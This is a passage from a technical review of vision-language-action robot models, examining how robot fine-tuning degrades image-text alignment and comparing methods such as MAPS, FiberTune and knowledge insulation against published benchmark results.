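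The result also doesn't apply directly to OpenVLA. In OTTER, the text vectors are part of the policy, so a wrong match between "carrot" and a patch can raise the action loss, and training can correct it. The fine-tuned version still did badly.

Freezing CLIP was not enough either, since the frozen version without patch selection succeeded in only 4% of trials on new tasks. In simulation, patch selection raised success only from 80% to 85% on familiar LIBERO tasks, but from 28% to 59% on ten tasks with changed objects. Apparently, a policy can learn from demonstrations to link the words it is trained on to the right objects even when it isn't given the match, but those links don't extend well to new objects.

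More robot data may have a similar effect. A version of π0-FAST trained on DROID reached 61% on the new pick-and-place tasks, about the same as OTTER, although it lacks OTTER's selection step and its robot training updated the vision encoder. DROID contains many pick-and-place recordings from the same kind of robot setup, so the two policies' training data were not comparable. Still, preserving CLIP's original match between images and text is evidently not the only way to handle new objects.

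### Signs, symbols and colours

VL-Think, the set of tasks that Kachaev and colleagues built, tests whether a VLA still understands things that its VLM understood. In each episode, a simulated WidowX arm has to put a carrot on the board that matches the instruction. The carrot always lies where the arm can grasp it reliably, so that most failures should come from choosing the wrong board. The eight tasks differ in what the boards show:

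- *Colour* and *shape* use instructions such as "Put the object on the blue shape" and "Put the object on the star".
- *Arrow* names a direction, and *parity* asks for an odd or even number.
- *Traffic*, *public information*, *laundry* and *weather* use 24 traffic signs, 14 public signs, 17 laundry symbols and 9 weather icons.

The VLM can't move a robot, so Kachaev and colleagues show it the first image of the episode and ask whether the named board is visible and, if so, whether it is on the left, in the centre or on the right. An answer counts as correct only if both parts are right. The table compares Prismatic with OpenVLA, and the last column gives a rough correction, explained below.

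| Task | Prismatic | OpenVLA | Change | OpenVLA, corrected upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Parity | 0.45 | 0.43 | −0.02 | 0.62 |
| Laundry | 0.37 | 0.30 | −0.07 | 0.43 |
| Shape | 0.59 | 0.40 | −0.19 | 0.58 |
| Traffic | 0.48 | 0.29 | −0.19 | 0.42 |
| Arrow | 0.47 | 0.26 | −0.21 | 0.38 |
| Weather | 0.62 | 0.32 | −0.30 | 0.46 |
| Public information | 0.62 | 0.24 | −0.38 | 0.35 |

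OpenVLA kept Prismatic's score on colours, while its scores fell most on public signs and weather icons. Kachaev and colleagues suggest that robot training erodes knowledge of things absent from robot recordings, and that knowledge of colours survives because they appear constantly in the recordings and help with control. One would expect this pattern if the action loss maintains only the image-text links that affect movements.

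The two columns of scores measure slightly different things, however. OpenVLA can choose the right board and still drop the carrot beside it, an error Prismatic can't make. Suppose OpenVLA chooses the right board with probability $c$ and, once it has chosen a board, places the carrot successfully with probability $e$. Its score is then $e\times c$. Since it scored 0.69 on colours, $e$ must be at least 0.69 if the movement is equally hard in every task. Dividing each score by 0.69 gives the highest possible value of $c$ for that task.

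With this correction, Prismatic's lead on shapes disappears and its lead on traffic signs shrinks to 6 points. It still leads by 16 points on weather icons and 27 on public signs. The correction favours OpenVLA because it assumes that every failure on the colour task was a clumsy placement. The true figures probably lie between the two OpenVLA columns. A real loss is therefore likely for public signs and weather icons, but less certain for shapes, arrows and traffic signs.

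Guessing also complicates the comparison. If each scene has three boards, as the possible answers suggest, choosing at random scores about a third. OpenVLA scored below that on arrows, laundry symbols, weather icons and both kinds of sign, so it may have had no useful understanding of these words. Prismatic's 0.37 on laundry symbols is also near a third, so OpenVLA had little to lose there. The small change on parity is equally hard to interpret, because Prismatic may have been mostly guessing.

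Prismatic may recognize a board but give its answer in the wrong form, which would make its score too low. OpenVLA had apparently been fine-tuned further on 1,400 simulated demonstrations, so some of its losses may come from that rather than from its original robot training.

Scores in this test can also vary a lot with the details of the evaluation. Qwen2.5-VL's score on weather icons fell from 0.70 in the preprint by Kachaev and colleagues to 0.48 in the published paper, and its score on colours fell from 0.87 to 0.73. Prismatic's and OpenVLA's scores stayed the same, but the changes in Qwen2.5-VL's scores are as large as many of the losses in the table.

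A fairer comparison would record which board the robot carries the carrot towards, whether or not the carrot lands there. It would also report how often each model succeeds when the board named in the instruction is chosen at random.

### Blocking attention to the words

Even if a VLA can still link a word to an object, it may not use that ability when it acts. To see which information the actions depend on, Shi and colleagues blocked attention between chosen groups of tokens in OpenVLA and π0.5 by setting the attention weights between them to zero in every layer. They left the models otherwise unchanged and ran 200 episodes on each of four LIBERO suites, including LIBERO-10 (also called LIBERO-Long).

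| Blocked attention | LIBERO-10 | Goal | Spatial | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA: none | 58.0% | 74.5% | 75.5% | 74.0% |
| OpenVLA: from actions to prompt | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenVLA: from actions to image | 1.0% | 16.0% | 44.0% | 32.5% |
| OpenVLA: from prompt to image | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| π0.5: none | 93.5% | 96.0% | 98.5% | 99.5% |
| π0.5: from actions to prompt | 39.0% | 96.5% | 99.0% | 98.0% |
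| π0.5: from actions to image | 0% | 4.0% | 0% | 0% |
| π0.5: between prompt and image | 0% | 11.5% | 77.0% | 71.5% |
| π0.5: between prompt and image, and from actions to prompt | 71.5% | 10.5% | 70.5% | 46.0% |

When the action tokens couldn't attend to the prompt, OpenVLA failed every time, but π0.5 succeeded almost as often as before on three suites. Shi and colleagues conclude that π0.5 relies mainly on a direct route from image to action, while OpenVLA relies on both the image and the prompt.

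In π0.5, the image tokens can attend to the instruction before any action begins. They may already encode which patch shows the object to pick up, in which case the actions no longer need the words. The difference between the two models therefore doesn't show that OpenVLA follows instructions and π0.5 ignores them.

OpenVLA's image tokens can't attend to the words, so the instruction can reach its actions only through the prompt. But blocking the prompt also blocked the fixed wording of OpenVLA's question and some formatting tokens. These appeared in every training example, so losing them could explain the failure on every task.

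A finer test on π0.5 suggests that it matters which prompt tokens are blocked. On LIBERO-10, blocking only the instruction's words lowered success from 93.5% to 86.0%, while blocking only two formatting tokens lowered it to 57.5%. The corresponding test for OpenVLA would block the instruction and leave the prompt's fixed wording in place.

OpenVLA's other results support the earlier explanation that visual information reaches the action tokens through the words of the prompt. The model still completed 44.0% of the LIBERO-Spatial trials when its action tokens could not attend directly to the image, so these tokens must have got their visual information from the prompt tokens, which had attended to the image.

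The last row of the table shows how π0.5 performed when the instruction had no way to influence its actions. The robot still completed 71.5% of trials on LIBERO-10 and 70.5% on LIBERO-Spatial, where each task has its own recognizable scene or arrangement of objects, so the model can infer the task from the image. LIBERO-Goal's ten tasks all take place in the same scene, and success there was 10.5%, about what a robot would achieve by doing the same task every time.

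High success on LIBERO-10, LIBERO-Spatial or LIBERO-Object is weak evidence that a VLA can interpret its instructions. LIBERO-Goal is a better test, although it uses the same ten instructions in training and evaluation.

Blocking attention can also disrupt a model in ways unrelated to the missing information. On LIBERO-10, π0.5 failed completely when prompt and image couldn't attend to each other, but succeeded 71.5% of the time when its actions couldn't attend to the prompt either, presumably because the prompt tokens had become misleading. Shi and colleagues warn against equating these failures with those in ordinary use.

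### Changed words and erased objects

In a more natural test, Shi and colleagues kept the scene the same and changed the objects named in seven LIBERO-10 instructions. They don't say which VLA produced these results. The rates are all multiples of 5%, which suggests that each comes from 20 trials.

| Original object | Object in the changed instruction | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
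| Tomato sauce | Ketchup | 55% | 60% |
| Butter | Milk | 100% | 90% |
| White mug, and yellow and white mug | Red coffee mug, and yellow coffee mug | 80% | 70% |
| White mug | Red mug | 75% | 100% |
| Moka pot | Frying pan | 75% | 30% |
| Black bowl | White bottle | 90% | 30% |
| Book | Mug | 90% | 30% |

Shi and colleagues treat unchanged success as a sign that the robot ignored the new wording, so "success" seems to mean completing the original task. If so, a robot told to pick up the red mug still placed the white one. When the new word named a different kind of object, such as a mug instead of a book, success fell by 45 to 60 points. The words evidently had some influence, but the robot may have been confused rather than reaching for the newly named object. Recording which object it touched first would show which happened.

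A change of colour had little effect, even though OpenVLA chose boards by colour fairly well in VL-Think. The two tests may have used different models. It could also be that a VLA can distinguish red from white but doesn't do so in a LIBERO scene where the training instruction was always the same.

Shi and colleagues found a similar result when they painted over the target object with background colour throughout the episode. OpenVLA still succeeded in 45.0% of trials on LIBERO-Goal, compared with 74.0% with normal images, and in 36.7% on LIBERO-Spatial, compared with 79.7%. It probably relied on positions that recur across the demonstrations. On LIBERO-Object, success fell from 70.0% to 0.3%, so relying on these positions only works in some scenes.

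### Which part is at fault

In OpenVLA's early trials, fine-tuning the encoder raised success on the object-choice tasks. This is evidence against the simple explanation that encoder training causes poor grounding, though the gain may have come only from better grasping. Training the encoder may also strengthen grounding for familiar objects, such as eggplants and bottles, while weakening it for signs and symbols. VL-Think's results are compatible with this, but they come from comparing whole models and can't identify which part changed.

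The encoder could have stopped distinguishing a star from a circle. The projector could be discarding the difference, or the language model could have lost the link between the word "star" and the features of stars. It's also possible that all these parts still work, but the model has learned from repetitive instructions to infer the task from the scene.

One result from Kachaev and colleagues suggests that the problem lies outside the vision encoder. They trained new linear probes on OpenVLA's visual features to recognize 100 ImageNet classes. Fine-tuning on the 1,400 demonstrations lowered accuracy only from 79.9% to 77.5%, so the features kept most of their information about visual categories. However, they report no figure for Prismatic, the model OpenVLA was built from, so the loss from OpenVLA's original robot training could be larger.

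They also compared two places to apply a loss that keeps OpenVLA's features close to those of another vision model. In tests with new objects and reworded instructions, average success was about 53% without this loss, 55% with it on the vision encoder and 61% with it on the middle of the language model. They conclude that most of the damage occurs in the language model's middle and later layers.

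That conclusion is plausible but goes beyond the evidence. The gradient from a loss in the language model also reaches the encoder, so this version may have preserved both the language model and the encoder. A remedy may also work best somewhere other than where the damage occurred.

Xu's probes fit the same explanation, since robot training made object properties harder to read from the tokens for an object's name but not from the image tokens. Together with the LIBERO results, this suggests that for everyday objects, the language model and repetitive instructions are more likely causes of the lost alignment than the vision encoder. The encoder remains a plausible cause for signs and symbols, because robot training does little to preserve their features.

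#### Swapping parts between two models

Swapping parts between Prismatic and OpenVLA would be one way to find out. OpenVLA started from Prismatic, so their parts have matching sizes. Most of the test could use VL-Think's question about a board's position, with every version answering in words to avoid comparing a VLM's answers with a robot's movements.

Swapping the parts directly could give misleading results, because they adapted to each other during training. Prismatic's projector might fail with OpenVLA's encoder even if the encoder had lost nothing. Each swap therefore needs a small linear adapter between the exchanged parts. The adapter should start as the identity matrix, which changes nothing, and be trained on questions about everyday objects, without any signs or symbols, because it could otherwise learn the missing concepts itself.

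The experiment could proceed as follows:

1. Test Prismatic with its own encoder and an adapter that has had the same training. This gives the baseline.
2. Replace only the encoder with OpenVLA's, train the adapter and check that the model can still locate everyday objects. Then ask about the signs and symbols.
3. Replace both the encoder and the projector with OpenVLA's, put the adapter after the projector and repeat the test.
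4. Give OpenVLA's language model Prismatic's encoder and projector. It may no longer answer questions in words, so train this adapter on robot recordings and observe which board the robot approaches. Compare the result with the unmodified OpenVLA on the same measure, using the colour task to check that the robot still moves properly.

| Result for signs and symbols | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
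| Prismatic does badly with OpenVLA's encoder | The encoder lost the distinctions or changed them in a way a linear adapter can't reverse |
| Prismatic does well with OpenVLA's encoder but badly once OpenVLA's projector is added | The projector discards the distinctions |
| Prismatic does well with both, and OpenVLA's language model does badly even with Prismatic's encoder and projector | The language model lost the links or doesn't use them |

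To tell whether the links between words and images are lost or only unused, one could freeze OpenVLA's encoder and projector and briefly train its language model on demonstrations that pair the same scene with different instructions. The instructions would mention familiar objects and colours but no signs. If the robot then chose the right signs as well, the links were probably intact and the model had only learned to ignore the words. If it improved only on objects and colours, the links for signs were probably lost.

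More than one part may contribute, in which case each swap would recover only some of the lost accuracy. A copy of the VLA trained with a frozen encoder would be a useful check, because encoder drift can't explain any grounding that the copy loses. But the check only works if the copy can still do the tasks. When Kachaev and colleagues froze OpenVLA's encoder during fine-tuning, success was 5% or less in all 13 test conditions, which is too low to tell whether the robot had understood the instruction.

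## Methods for adapting the encoder while limiting the drift

Freezing the vision encoder preserves its contrastive alignment with text but often leaves the robot unable to do its tasks, whereas ordinary fine-tuning usually makes the robot more capable but does nothing to preserve the alignment. Several methods adapt the encoder while trying to limit the drift. They were designed to help robots cope with unfamiliar scenes and instructions, and none appears to have been tested for whether the adapted encoder still matches its original text encoder. Whether a method would preserve the alignment therefore has to be judged mostly from its design.

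### A frozen encoder beside a trainable one

The simplest way to keep the old features is to keep the old encoder. Grover, Gopalkrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Generalization in Vision–Language–Action Models by Preserving Pretrained Representations*, use one frozen and one trainable vision encoder and join their outputs end to end:

$$z=\big[\phi_{\text{frozen}}(\text{image})\ \|\ \phi_{\text{train}}(\text{image})\big]$$

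One method pairs a frozen vision encoder with a trainable one and uses the ordinary action loss. If a VLA has only one vision encoder, as π0 does, this method duplicates it and freezes one copy. OpenVLA already has two, so the method freezes one and trains the other, much like the partial freezing in *MAPS*.

Several versions of OpenVLA were each trained from the original VLM on RT-1, a dataset of real robot demonstrations. Some versions wrote actions as strings of digits and were trained on image-text data as well as the robot data. The SimplerEnv tests involved picking up a can, opening and closing a drawer, and moving one object near another.

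| Version of OpenVLA | Familiar scenes | Varied scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 35.0% | 52.4% |
| One encoder frozen | 55.6% | not reported |
| Digit strings and image-text data | 78.2% | 73.1% |
| All three changes | 78.5% | 76.6% |

The rise from 35.0% to 55.6% agrees with the scores for the four tasks, each tested over 300 episodes. But it comes from scenes that closely resemble the training data, so it doesn't measure generalization. The baseline, ordinary OpenVLA, oddly did better when the backgrounds, lighting and textures varied than when they were familiar, so some of the 20-point gain may reflect an unusually poor baseline. With the other two changes in place, freezing one encoder added only 0.3 points in familiar scenes and 3.5 in varied ones.

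For contrastive alignment, it matters which of OpenVLA's encoders stays frozen. Freezing SigLIP preserves its match with text exactly, whereas freezing DINOv2 leaves SigLIP free to drift. A duplicated encoder avoids this problem, because the VLA always contains an intact copy. Any concept probe that worked on the original encoder will still work on that copy. (In π0 the copy comes from PaliGemma, so it preserves only as much contrastive alignment as PaliGemma's own training left.)

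However, the policy may learn to ignore the frozen copy. Researchers could then decode "hand" from the frozen features even though the robot acted only on the trainable ones. They could test for this by replacing the frozen tokens with those from another image and checking whether the action changes.

*MAPS* tested MiniVLA-VQ with a full second set of encoders, which increased the model from 1.5 to 2.5 billion parameters. Success on LIBERO-90 stayed at 79%, and success on the out-of-distribution (OOD) tasks rose from zero to 3.75% (15 of 400 trials).

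### Moving the weights back

Another approach is to train the encoder freely and then undo part of the change. It goes back to WiSE-FT, a method for fine-tuned CLIP classifiers that averages the weights from before and after fine-tuning:

$$\theta_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{pretrained}}+\alpha\,\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}$$

In the small linear model described earlier, training moved an image's features from $(1,0)$ to $(2,1)$, and their cosine with the right caption fell from 1 to 0.894. Averaging the weights from before and after training equally gives features of $(1.5,0.5)$ and a cosine of 0.949. A deep network isn't linear in its weights, so its average may not behave like a compromise between the two models.

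A VLA presents a further difficulty, because its language model has adapted to the fine-tuned visual tokens and may not cope with a sudden change. *ReVLA* therefore returns the vision weights to their pretrained values gradually while the language model continues to train. If $\beta$ rises from 0 to 1 during this stage, the encoder's weights are

$$\omega_\beta=(1-\beta)\,\omega_{\text{VLA}}+\beta\,\omega_{\text{pretrained}}$$

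At $\beta=1$ the encoder has its published weights again, so it regains its contrastive alignment. The robot then acts on the same features as a VLA with a frozen encoder, but its language model first learned to act with adapted features. *VLM4VLA* gives some reason to doubt that this helps, since teaching a language model to predict actions beforehand hardly helped when the encoder stayed frozen. However, that language model had never worked with adapted visual features. A fair control for *ReVLA* would freeze the encoder from the start and train for the same total number of steps.

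*Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026) proposes merging parameters after robot training, without further training either source model. This avoids *ReVLA*'s extra training run, but the rest of the model cannot adjust to the merged weights. The merging is meant to restore the VLM's abilities, which depend on alignment with the language model and not on the old text encoder.

### Limiting how far the weights move

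The encoder can also be held near its starting point throughout training. L2-SP, an older method for image classifiers, adds a penalty on the distance from the pretrained weights $\theta_0$:

$$L=L_{\text{action}}(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2$$

The penalty pulls on every weight at every step, including weights whose changes help the robot. Selective projection decay (SPD) is more sparing. Let $g_t$ be the gradient of the action loss and $\tilde\theta_t$ the weights after an ordinary update. In the form that *MAPS* uses, SPD computes

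$$c_t=-g_t\cdot(\theta_{t-1}-\theta_0),\qquad r_t=\frac{\max\big(0,\ \|\tilde\theta_t-\theta_0\|-\|\theta_{t-1}-\theta_0\|\big)}{\|\tilde\theta_t-\theta_0\|}$$

If $c_t$ is negative, it corrects the update to

$$\theta_t=\tilde\theta_t-\lambda\,r_t\,(\tilde\theta_t-\theta_0)$$

and otherwise it leaves the update alone.

Suppose a single weight started at 0 and is now at 1, with a gradient of 0.5. Moving the weight back towards 0 would reduce the action loss, and $c_t$ is −0.5. If the optimizer's momentum from earlier steps still carries the weight to 1.25, $r_t$ is 0.2. SPD then returns the weight to 1 with $\lambda=1$, or moves it to 0.5 with $\lambda=3$.

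SPD therefore corrects a layer only when moving it back would also reduce the action loss. It can remove overshoot and noise, but it doesn't oppose drift that steadily improves the predicted actions. If robot training breaks image-text alignment because doing so helps control, SPD offers little protection, whereas L2-SP would still pull the weights back.

*MAPS* keeps SPD's rule but varies $\lambda$ across the model. For stage $k$ of $K$, ordered from DINOv2 through SigLIP and the projector to the language model, it sets

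$$\lambda_k=\lambda_{\max}\left(1-\frac{k-1}{K-1}\right)$$

With one stage per component and $\lambda_{\max}=3$, $\lambda$ would be 3 for DINOv2, 2 for SigLIP, 1 for the projector and 0 for the language model. New parts such as the action head train freely because they have no pretrained weights to return to.

| Model and test | In-distribution, before and after | OOD, before and after |
|---|---|---|
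| MiniVLA-OFT, SimplerEnv | 13.5% → 30.0% | 8.9% → 35.8% |
| MiniVLA-VQ, SimplerEnv | 44.0% → 42.5% | 32.9% → 34.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, SimplerEnv | 23.0% → 23.0% | 8.7% → 17.1% |
| MiniVLA-OFT, real Franka arm | 40.0% → 72.5% | 22.5% → 52.5% |

The real-robot gain is large, from 9 to 21 successes in 40 OOD trials. But the biggest gains were again on MiniVLA-OFT, whose ordinary fine-tuning seems to have gone badly. Freezing DINOv2 had already brought that model to 30.5% and 33.6% on SimplerEnv, so the schedule's advantage over a much simpler method is small. The schedule did much better out of distribution than SPD with the same $\lambda$ everywhere, which reached 13.6%.

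The schedule is also poorly suited to preserving contrastive alignment. It constrains DINOv2 more tightly than SigLIP, although only SigLIP is aligned with text. The team measured the change in weights and found that SigLIP's had moved farther than DINOv2's.

How far the weights move is only a rough guide to how well the image features still match the text. In a linear encoder that starts as the identity matrix, adding 0.5 to one entry can change the features $(1,0)$ to $(1.5,0)$, which leaves their direction unchanged. Adding 0.5 to a different entry moves the weights equally far but can change the features to $(1,0.5)$, whose cosine similarity with the original features is 0.894.

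### Matching features to a frozen teacher

Instead of the weights, one can constrain the features. Kachaev and colleagues add a loss that keeps OpenVLA's visual tokens close to the patch features of a frozen vision model, called the teacher:

$$L=L_{\text{action}}-\frac{\lambda}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\cos\big(P(h_j),\,z_j\big)$$

Here $h_j$ is the token for patch $j$ in the middle layers of the language model, $z_j$ is the teacher's feature for that patch, and $P$ is a small adapter that converts one into the format of the other. The value of $\lambda$ is 0.2. The teacher's features can be computed once in advance, so training takes hardly any more compute.

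The method works best when the adapter stays fixed. On tests with new objects and reworded instructions, making the adapter trainable lowered average success from 61% to 54%, about the same as training without the loss. Kachaev and colleagues suspect that training then reduces the loss by changing the adapter. Changes in a projector can similarly compensate for drift in the encoder and hide it.

They also compared teachers. The first row below averages their results without a teacher.

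| Teacher | New objects and wording | New textures and backgrounds | Changed positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 66% | 33% |
| SigLIP | 54% | 65% | 35% |
| Theia | 56% | 67% | 36% |
| DINOv2 | 57% | 69% | 37% |
| C-RADIOv3 | 61% | 72% | 39% |

SigLIP was almost no help as a teacher, and DINOv2, which was trained without text, did somewhat better. The robot's gains from its teacher therefore don't seem to have come mainly from contrastive alignment.

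#### Matching only what the actions don't need

Keeping all the features near a teacher's may prevent changes that control requires. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *FIBERTUNE*, try to avoid this conflict by constraining only the part of the features that doesn't help predict actions. During training, FiberTune does the following:

1. It fits a linear probe that predicts the demonstrated action from the average visual token.
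2. It removes the directions that the probe uses from every token. If $R$ holds the tokens and $P_{\text{probe}}$ projects onto those directions, the remainder is $R_{\text{pf}}=R(I-P_{\text{probe}})$.
3. It matches this remainder to a frozen teacher through a fixed adapter, and rewards variation that is spread over many directions.

The full loss is

$$L=L_{\text{action}}+\lambda_{\text{align}}L_{\text{align}}(R_{\text{pf}})+\lambda_{\text{rank}}L_{\text{rank}}(R_{\text{pf}})$$

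For example, if the probe used only the first of two features, a token $(3,2)$ would become $(0,2)$, and the teacher could influence only the second feature. If the difference between a star and a circle never changes the action in the robot data, it might well lie in a direction the probe does not use.

On Calvin, an already adapted π0.5 completed all five tasks in 72.1% of sequences with FiberTune, up from 61.4%. On LIBERO, most gains were about one point, though OpenVLA-OFT improved from 42.5% to 49.0% when it started from a general checkpoint. These figures come from one training seed per setting. On a real arm, successes rose from 93 to 100 out of 128 trials, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

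Lin and colleagues also report that linear CKA between the remainder and the teacher rose in every setting, including from 0.20 to 0.47 in that Calvin experiment. The training encourages this similarity, so the rise mainly confirms that the loss worked. CKA doesn't test contrastive alignment, because rotating the features doesn't change it.

#### When a teacher does harm

Feature matching assumes that the teacher's features are better than the VLA's own. That may not hold for a strong VLA, according to *Representation Alignment Is Only as Good as the Teacher's Behavioral Structure* by Zhang, Chen and colleagues (November 2026; not the Zhang and Chen of *VLM4VLA*). They fine-tuned π0.5 on 16 simulated two-armed tasks while matching its features to those of one of 14 teachers. Without a teacher, the fine-tuned π0.5 succeeded in 84.0% of trials in familiar scenes and 58.1% in scenes with distracting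 objects and changed textures and lighting.

Eleven of the teachers were off-the-shelf vision encoders, including SigLIP and DINOv2. None raised success in familiar scenes by more than one point, and all lowered it by 10 to 39 points in the perturbed scenes. When the robot failed, it was usually because it misplaced its gripper.

To explain this, Zhang and colleagues measure whether states with similar features lead to similar expert movements. For one task with a set of states $\mathcal{S}$, their behavioural structure metric (BSM) is

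$$\text{BSM}=1-\frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{S}}\frac{\text{average distance between the next actions of } i \text{ and its 10 nearest neighbours}}{\text{average distance between the next actions of } i \text{ and a random state}}$$

If neighbours' actions differ by 0.2 and random states' actions by 0.5, the BSM score for a task is 0.6. The published score is the average over tasks. BSM resembles the S² score described earlier, but it compares states within the same task.

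Across the 14 teachers, BSM had a correlation of 0.87 with success in the perturbed scenes. In familiar scenes, the correlation was 0.49 and not statistically significant. Every off-the-shelf encoder scored below π0.5, so matching them would move π0.5's features towards a less useful arrangement.

The correlation of 0.87 probably overstates how well BSM ranks ordinary encoders. Success in the perturbed scenes ranged from 7% to 83%, but the off-the-shelf encoders covered only about 19% to 48%. The extremes must come from the three reference teachers: an untrained network, a fine-tuned π0, and a π0.5 trained on demonstrations from perturbed scenes. A few extreme points alone can produce a high correlation. The π0.5 teacher was also trained on perturbations absent from the student's training data, so this exposure, rather than behavioural structure, may explain its benefit.

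The comparison with weaker VLAs is more convincing. OpenVLA-OFT had a BSM of 0.314, against 0.509 for DINOv2, and matching it to DINOv2 raised average success from 17.5% to 25.8%. This fits the gains Kachaev and colleagues got with OpenVLA. FiberTune's gains with π0.5 are harder to reconcile with the study, though FiberTune's filter may prevent the harm. Running FiberTune on the perturbed two-armed tasks would show whether it does.

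Zhang and colleagues recommend choosing a teacher with a higher BSM than the student and dropping it once the student's score stops rising above the teacher's. On SmolVLA, this raised the average success rate from 31.6% to 36.2%. Keeping the same teacher throughout gave 35.9%, so stopping early mostly saves computation.

An encoder could score well on BSM and still do poorly on concept probes. Picking up a red cup and a blue cup from the same spot takes the same movement, so features that ignored colour would place the two scenes close together. This would raise the BSM score, but a probe for "red" would fail on those features.

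### Writing actions as language

The methods so far restrain the weights or the features directly. Another approach is to give the model a task that requires less change. In *Actions as Language*, Hancock, Wu and colleagues (2025) write robot actions in ordinary words and numbers, such as "move forward by 4.2 centimeters", instead of assigning them to rare tokens. They then train the 12-billion-parameter VLM Gemma 3 using only low-rank adaptation (LoRA).

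Their model, VLM2VLA, first names the next subtask $l$, then describes a rough motion $m$, and finally writes the movements $a$ as text:

$$p(a,m,l\mid \text{image},\text{instruction})=p(l\mid \text{image},\text{instruction})\;p(m\mid l,\text{image})\;p(a\mid m,l,\text{image})$$

The loss is the usual cross-entropy on the text. Before any robot training, Gemma already assigned these sentences a much higher probability than actions encoded as rare tokens. That should make the first updates smaller, since the gradient is smaller when the correct token is already likely.

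Hancock and colleagues report that VLM2VLA kept over 85% of the VLM's performance on questions about images. They also ran more than 800 trials on a real robot, including tasks with instructions in other languages. With LoRA, actions written as text gave better control than a version that replaced the digits with rarely used tokens. The approach has practical limits. The robot's commands covered only changes in the hand's position, not its rotation, and a separate model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had to check whether each subtask was finished.

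Good answers about images are evidence that the vision encoder is aligned with the language model, but they don't show that it still matches its text encoder. Hancock and colleagues apply LoRA to all of Gemma's linear modules, and if these include the vision encoder, it can drift like any other. Kachaev and colleagues also used LoRA on every linear layer, and their new ImageNet probe still lost 2.4 points of accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning.

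### Insulating the VLM from the action expert

VLAs such as π0 have an additional source of drift. They produce movements with an action expert, a smaller network that attends to the VLM's features and turns random noise into a continuous command. The expert starts from random weights, so its first gradients are a poor guide for the pretrained parts of the model. Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, block these gradients and instead train the VLM to predict the same movements as discrete tokens. Their loss has a part for each:

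$$L=-\sum_j \log p(\text{token}_j)\;+\;\alpha\,\big\|\varepsilon-a-f(a^{\tau},\text{VLM features})\big\|^2$$

The tokens include discretized actions and ordinary text. In the second part, $a$ is the recorded movement, $\varepsilon$ is random noise, and $a^\tau$ is a mixture of the two. The expert $f$ learns to predict the difference between $a$ and $\varepsilon$.

The blocking takes place where the expert attends to the VLM. If the subscript $b$ marks the VLM and $a$ the expert, the expert's attention output is

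$$E_a=P_{ab}\,\mathrm{sg}(V_b)+P_{aa}V_a$$

The operator $\mathrm{sg}$ passes a value forward unchanged but sends no gradient back. $V$ holds the content that tokens pass on, and $P$ the attention weights, whose calculation blocks the VLM's side in the same way. As a result, the expert's loss contributes nothing to the gradient for the vision encoder's weights $\omega$:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\omega}=-\frac{\partial}{\partial\omega}\sum_j\log p(\text{token}_j)$$

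Insulation stops the expert's gradients from causing drift, but it doesn't freeze the vision encoder. Gradients from errors on the discrete actions still reach the encoder through the language model, as they do in OpenVLA, and remain a cause of drift. Driess and colleagues list the image encoder among the parts that an expert's gradients can disturb, which also implies that it is normally trained.

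The VLM still needs the remaining gradient. When Driess and colleagues froze the whole VLM and trained only the new parts, the robot's performance fell to 0%. π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps as the insulated model to reach similar performance at clearing a table. The insulated model also followed instructions better. On the DROID tasks, it scored 0.55 ± 0.09 and π0 scored 0.49 ± 0.09, a difference within the margin of error.

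#### Training on web data at the same time

Driess and colleagues also mix in captions, questions about images and object-locating tasks. This web data helped most when the robot had to move objects it hadn't seen in training. In some tests, web data was enough for the robot to follow instructions well even when the expert's gradient wasn't blocked. Grover and colleagues raised OpenVLA's success in familiar scenes from 35.0% to 51.1% by making half of every batch image-text data. Hancock and colleagues object that finding the right mixture takes substantial resources, because each attempt requires training and testing another VLA.

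Training on web data penalizes the encoder for confusing a dog with a horse, which training on robot recordings does not. But the penalty comes through the VLA's own language model, so the projector can still compensate if the encoder's features rotate. Web data should therefore help alignment with the language model and the accuracy of probes trained after fine-tuning, but it doesn't keep the features aligned with SigLIP's text encoder.

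### Better robots without restored text alignment

The main methods differ in what they hold fixed and in what their developers measured.

| Method | What stays fixed | Main extra cost | Measured besides robot success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second encoder | One encoder | 50–130% more time per action, together with digit strings | New linear probe, questions about images |
| *ReVLA* | The pretrained vision weights, once restored | Another training run | Depth information |
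| *MAPS* | Nothing, but vision weights stay near their start | A stored copy of the pretrained weights | Distance between weights |
| Kachaev and colleagues' loss | Teacher and adapter | Teacher features, computed in advance | New linear probe, VL-Think |
| FiberTune | Teacher and adapter | Teacher and action probe during training | CKA and spread of the features |
| VLM2VLA | Original weight matrices, with LoRA corrections added | Relabelled demonstrations and a second model as checker | Questions about images |
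| Insulation | Nothing, but one gradient is blocked | About 20% more computation in training | Instruction following |

A rise in OOD success does not by itself show that the encoder has recovered its alignment with text. Most OOD tests change textures, lighting, positions or objects, and a robot can handle a new tablecloth, for example, without linking images to words. A constraint on the weights or features can also help by stopping the model from memorizing a small dataset, as *MAPS* suggests for its real-robot experiments.

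Kachaev and colleagues' model got better at its tasks without regaining its VLM's much better handling of traffic signs and weather icons. Their loss improved OOD success in nearly every condition, and in VL-Think it raised the score on colours from 0.69 to 0.82 and on shapes from 0.40 to 0.48. But the score on traffic signs went from 0.29 to 0.28, and on weather icons from 0.32 to 0.27. VL-Think tests language-model alignment, and no corresponding figures exist for contrastive alignment.

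#### Adding an image-text loss

A direct way to preserve contrastive alignment would be to bring back the loss that created it. For OpenVLA, each training step could include a batch of captioned photographs as well as robot recordings:

$$L=L_{\text{action}}+\mu\,L_{\text{SigLIP}}(x,y)$$

As in the direct test of contrastive alignment, the image vectors $x$ would come from the VLA's SigLIP encoder with the published last block and pooling head, and the text vectors $y$ from the published text encoder. These published parts would stay frozen, so one could compute the text vectors once and store them. The extra computation should be modest because the photographs would not need to pass through the 7-billion-parameter language model.

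Fixing the text vectors would prevent the projector from compensating for a rotation of the image features, as it can under the action loss or a captioning loss.

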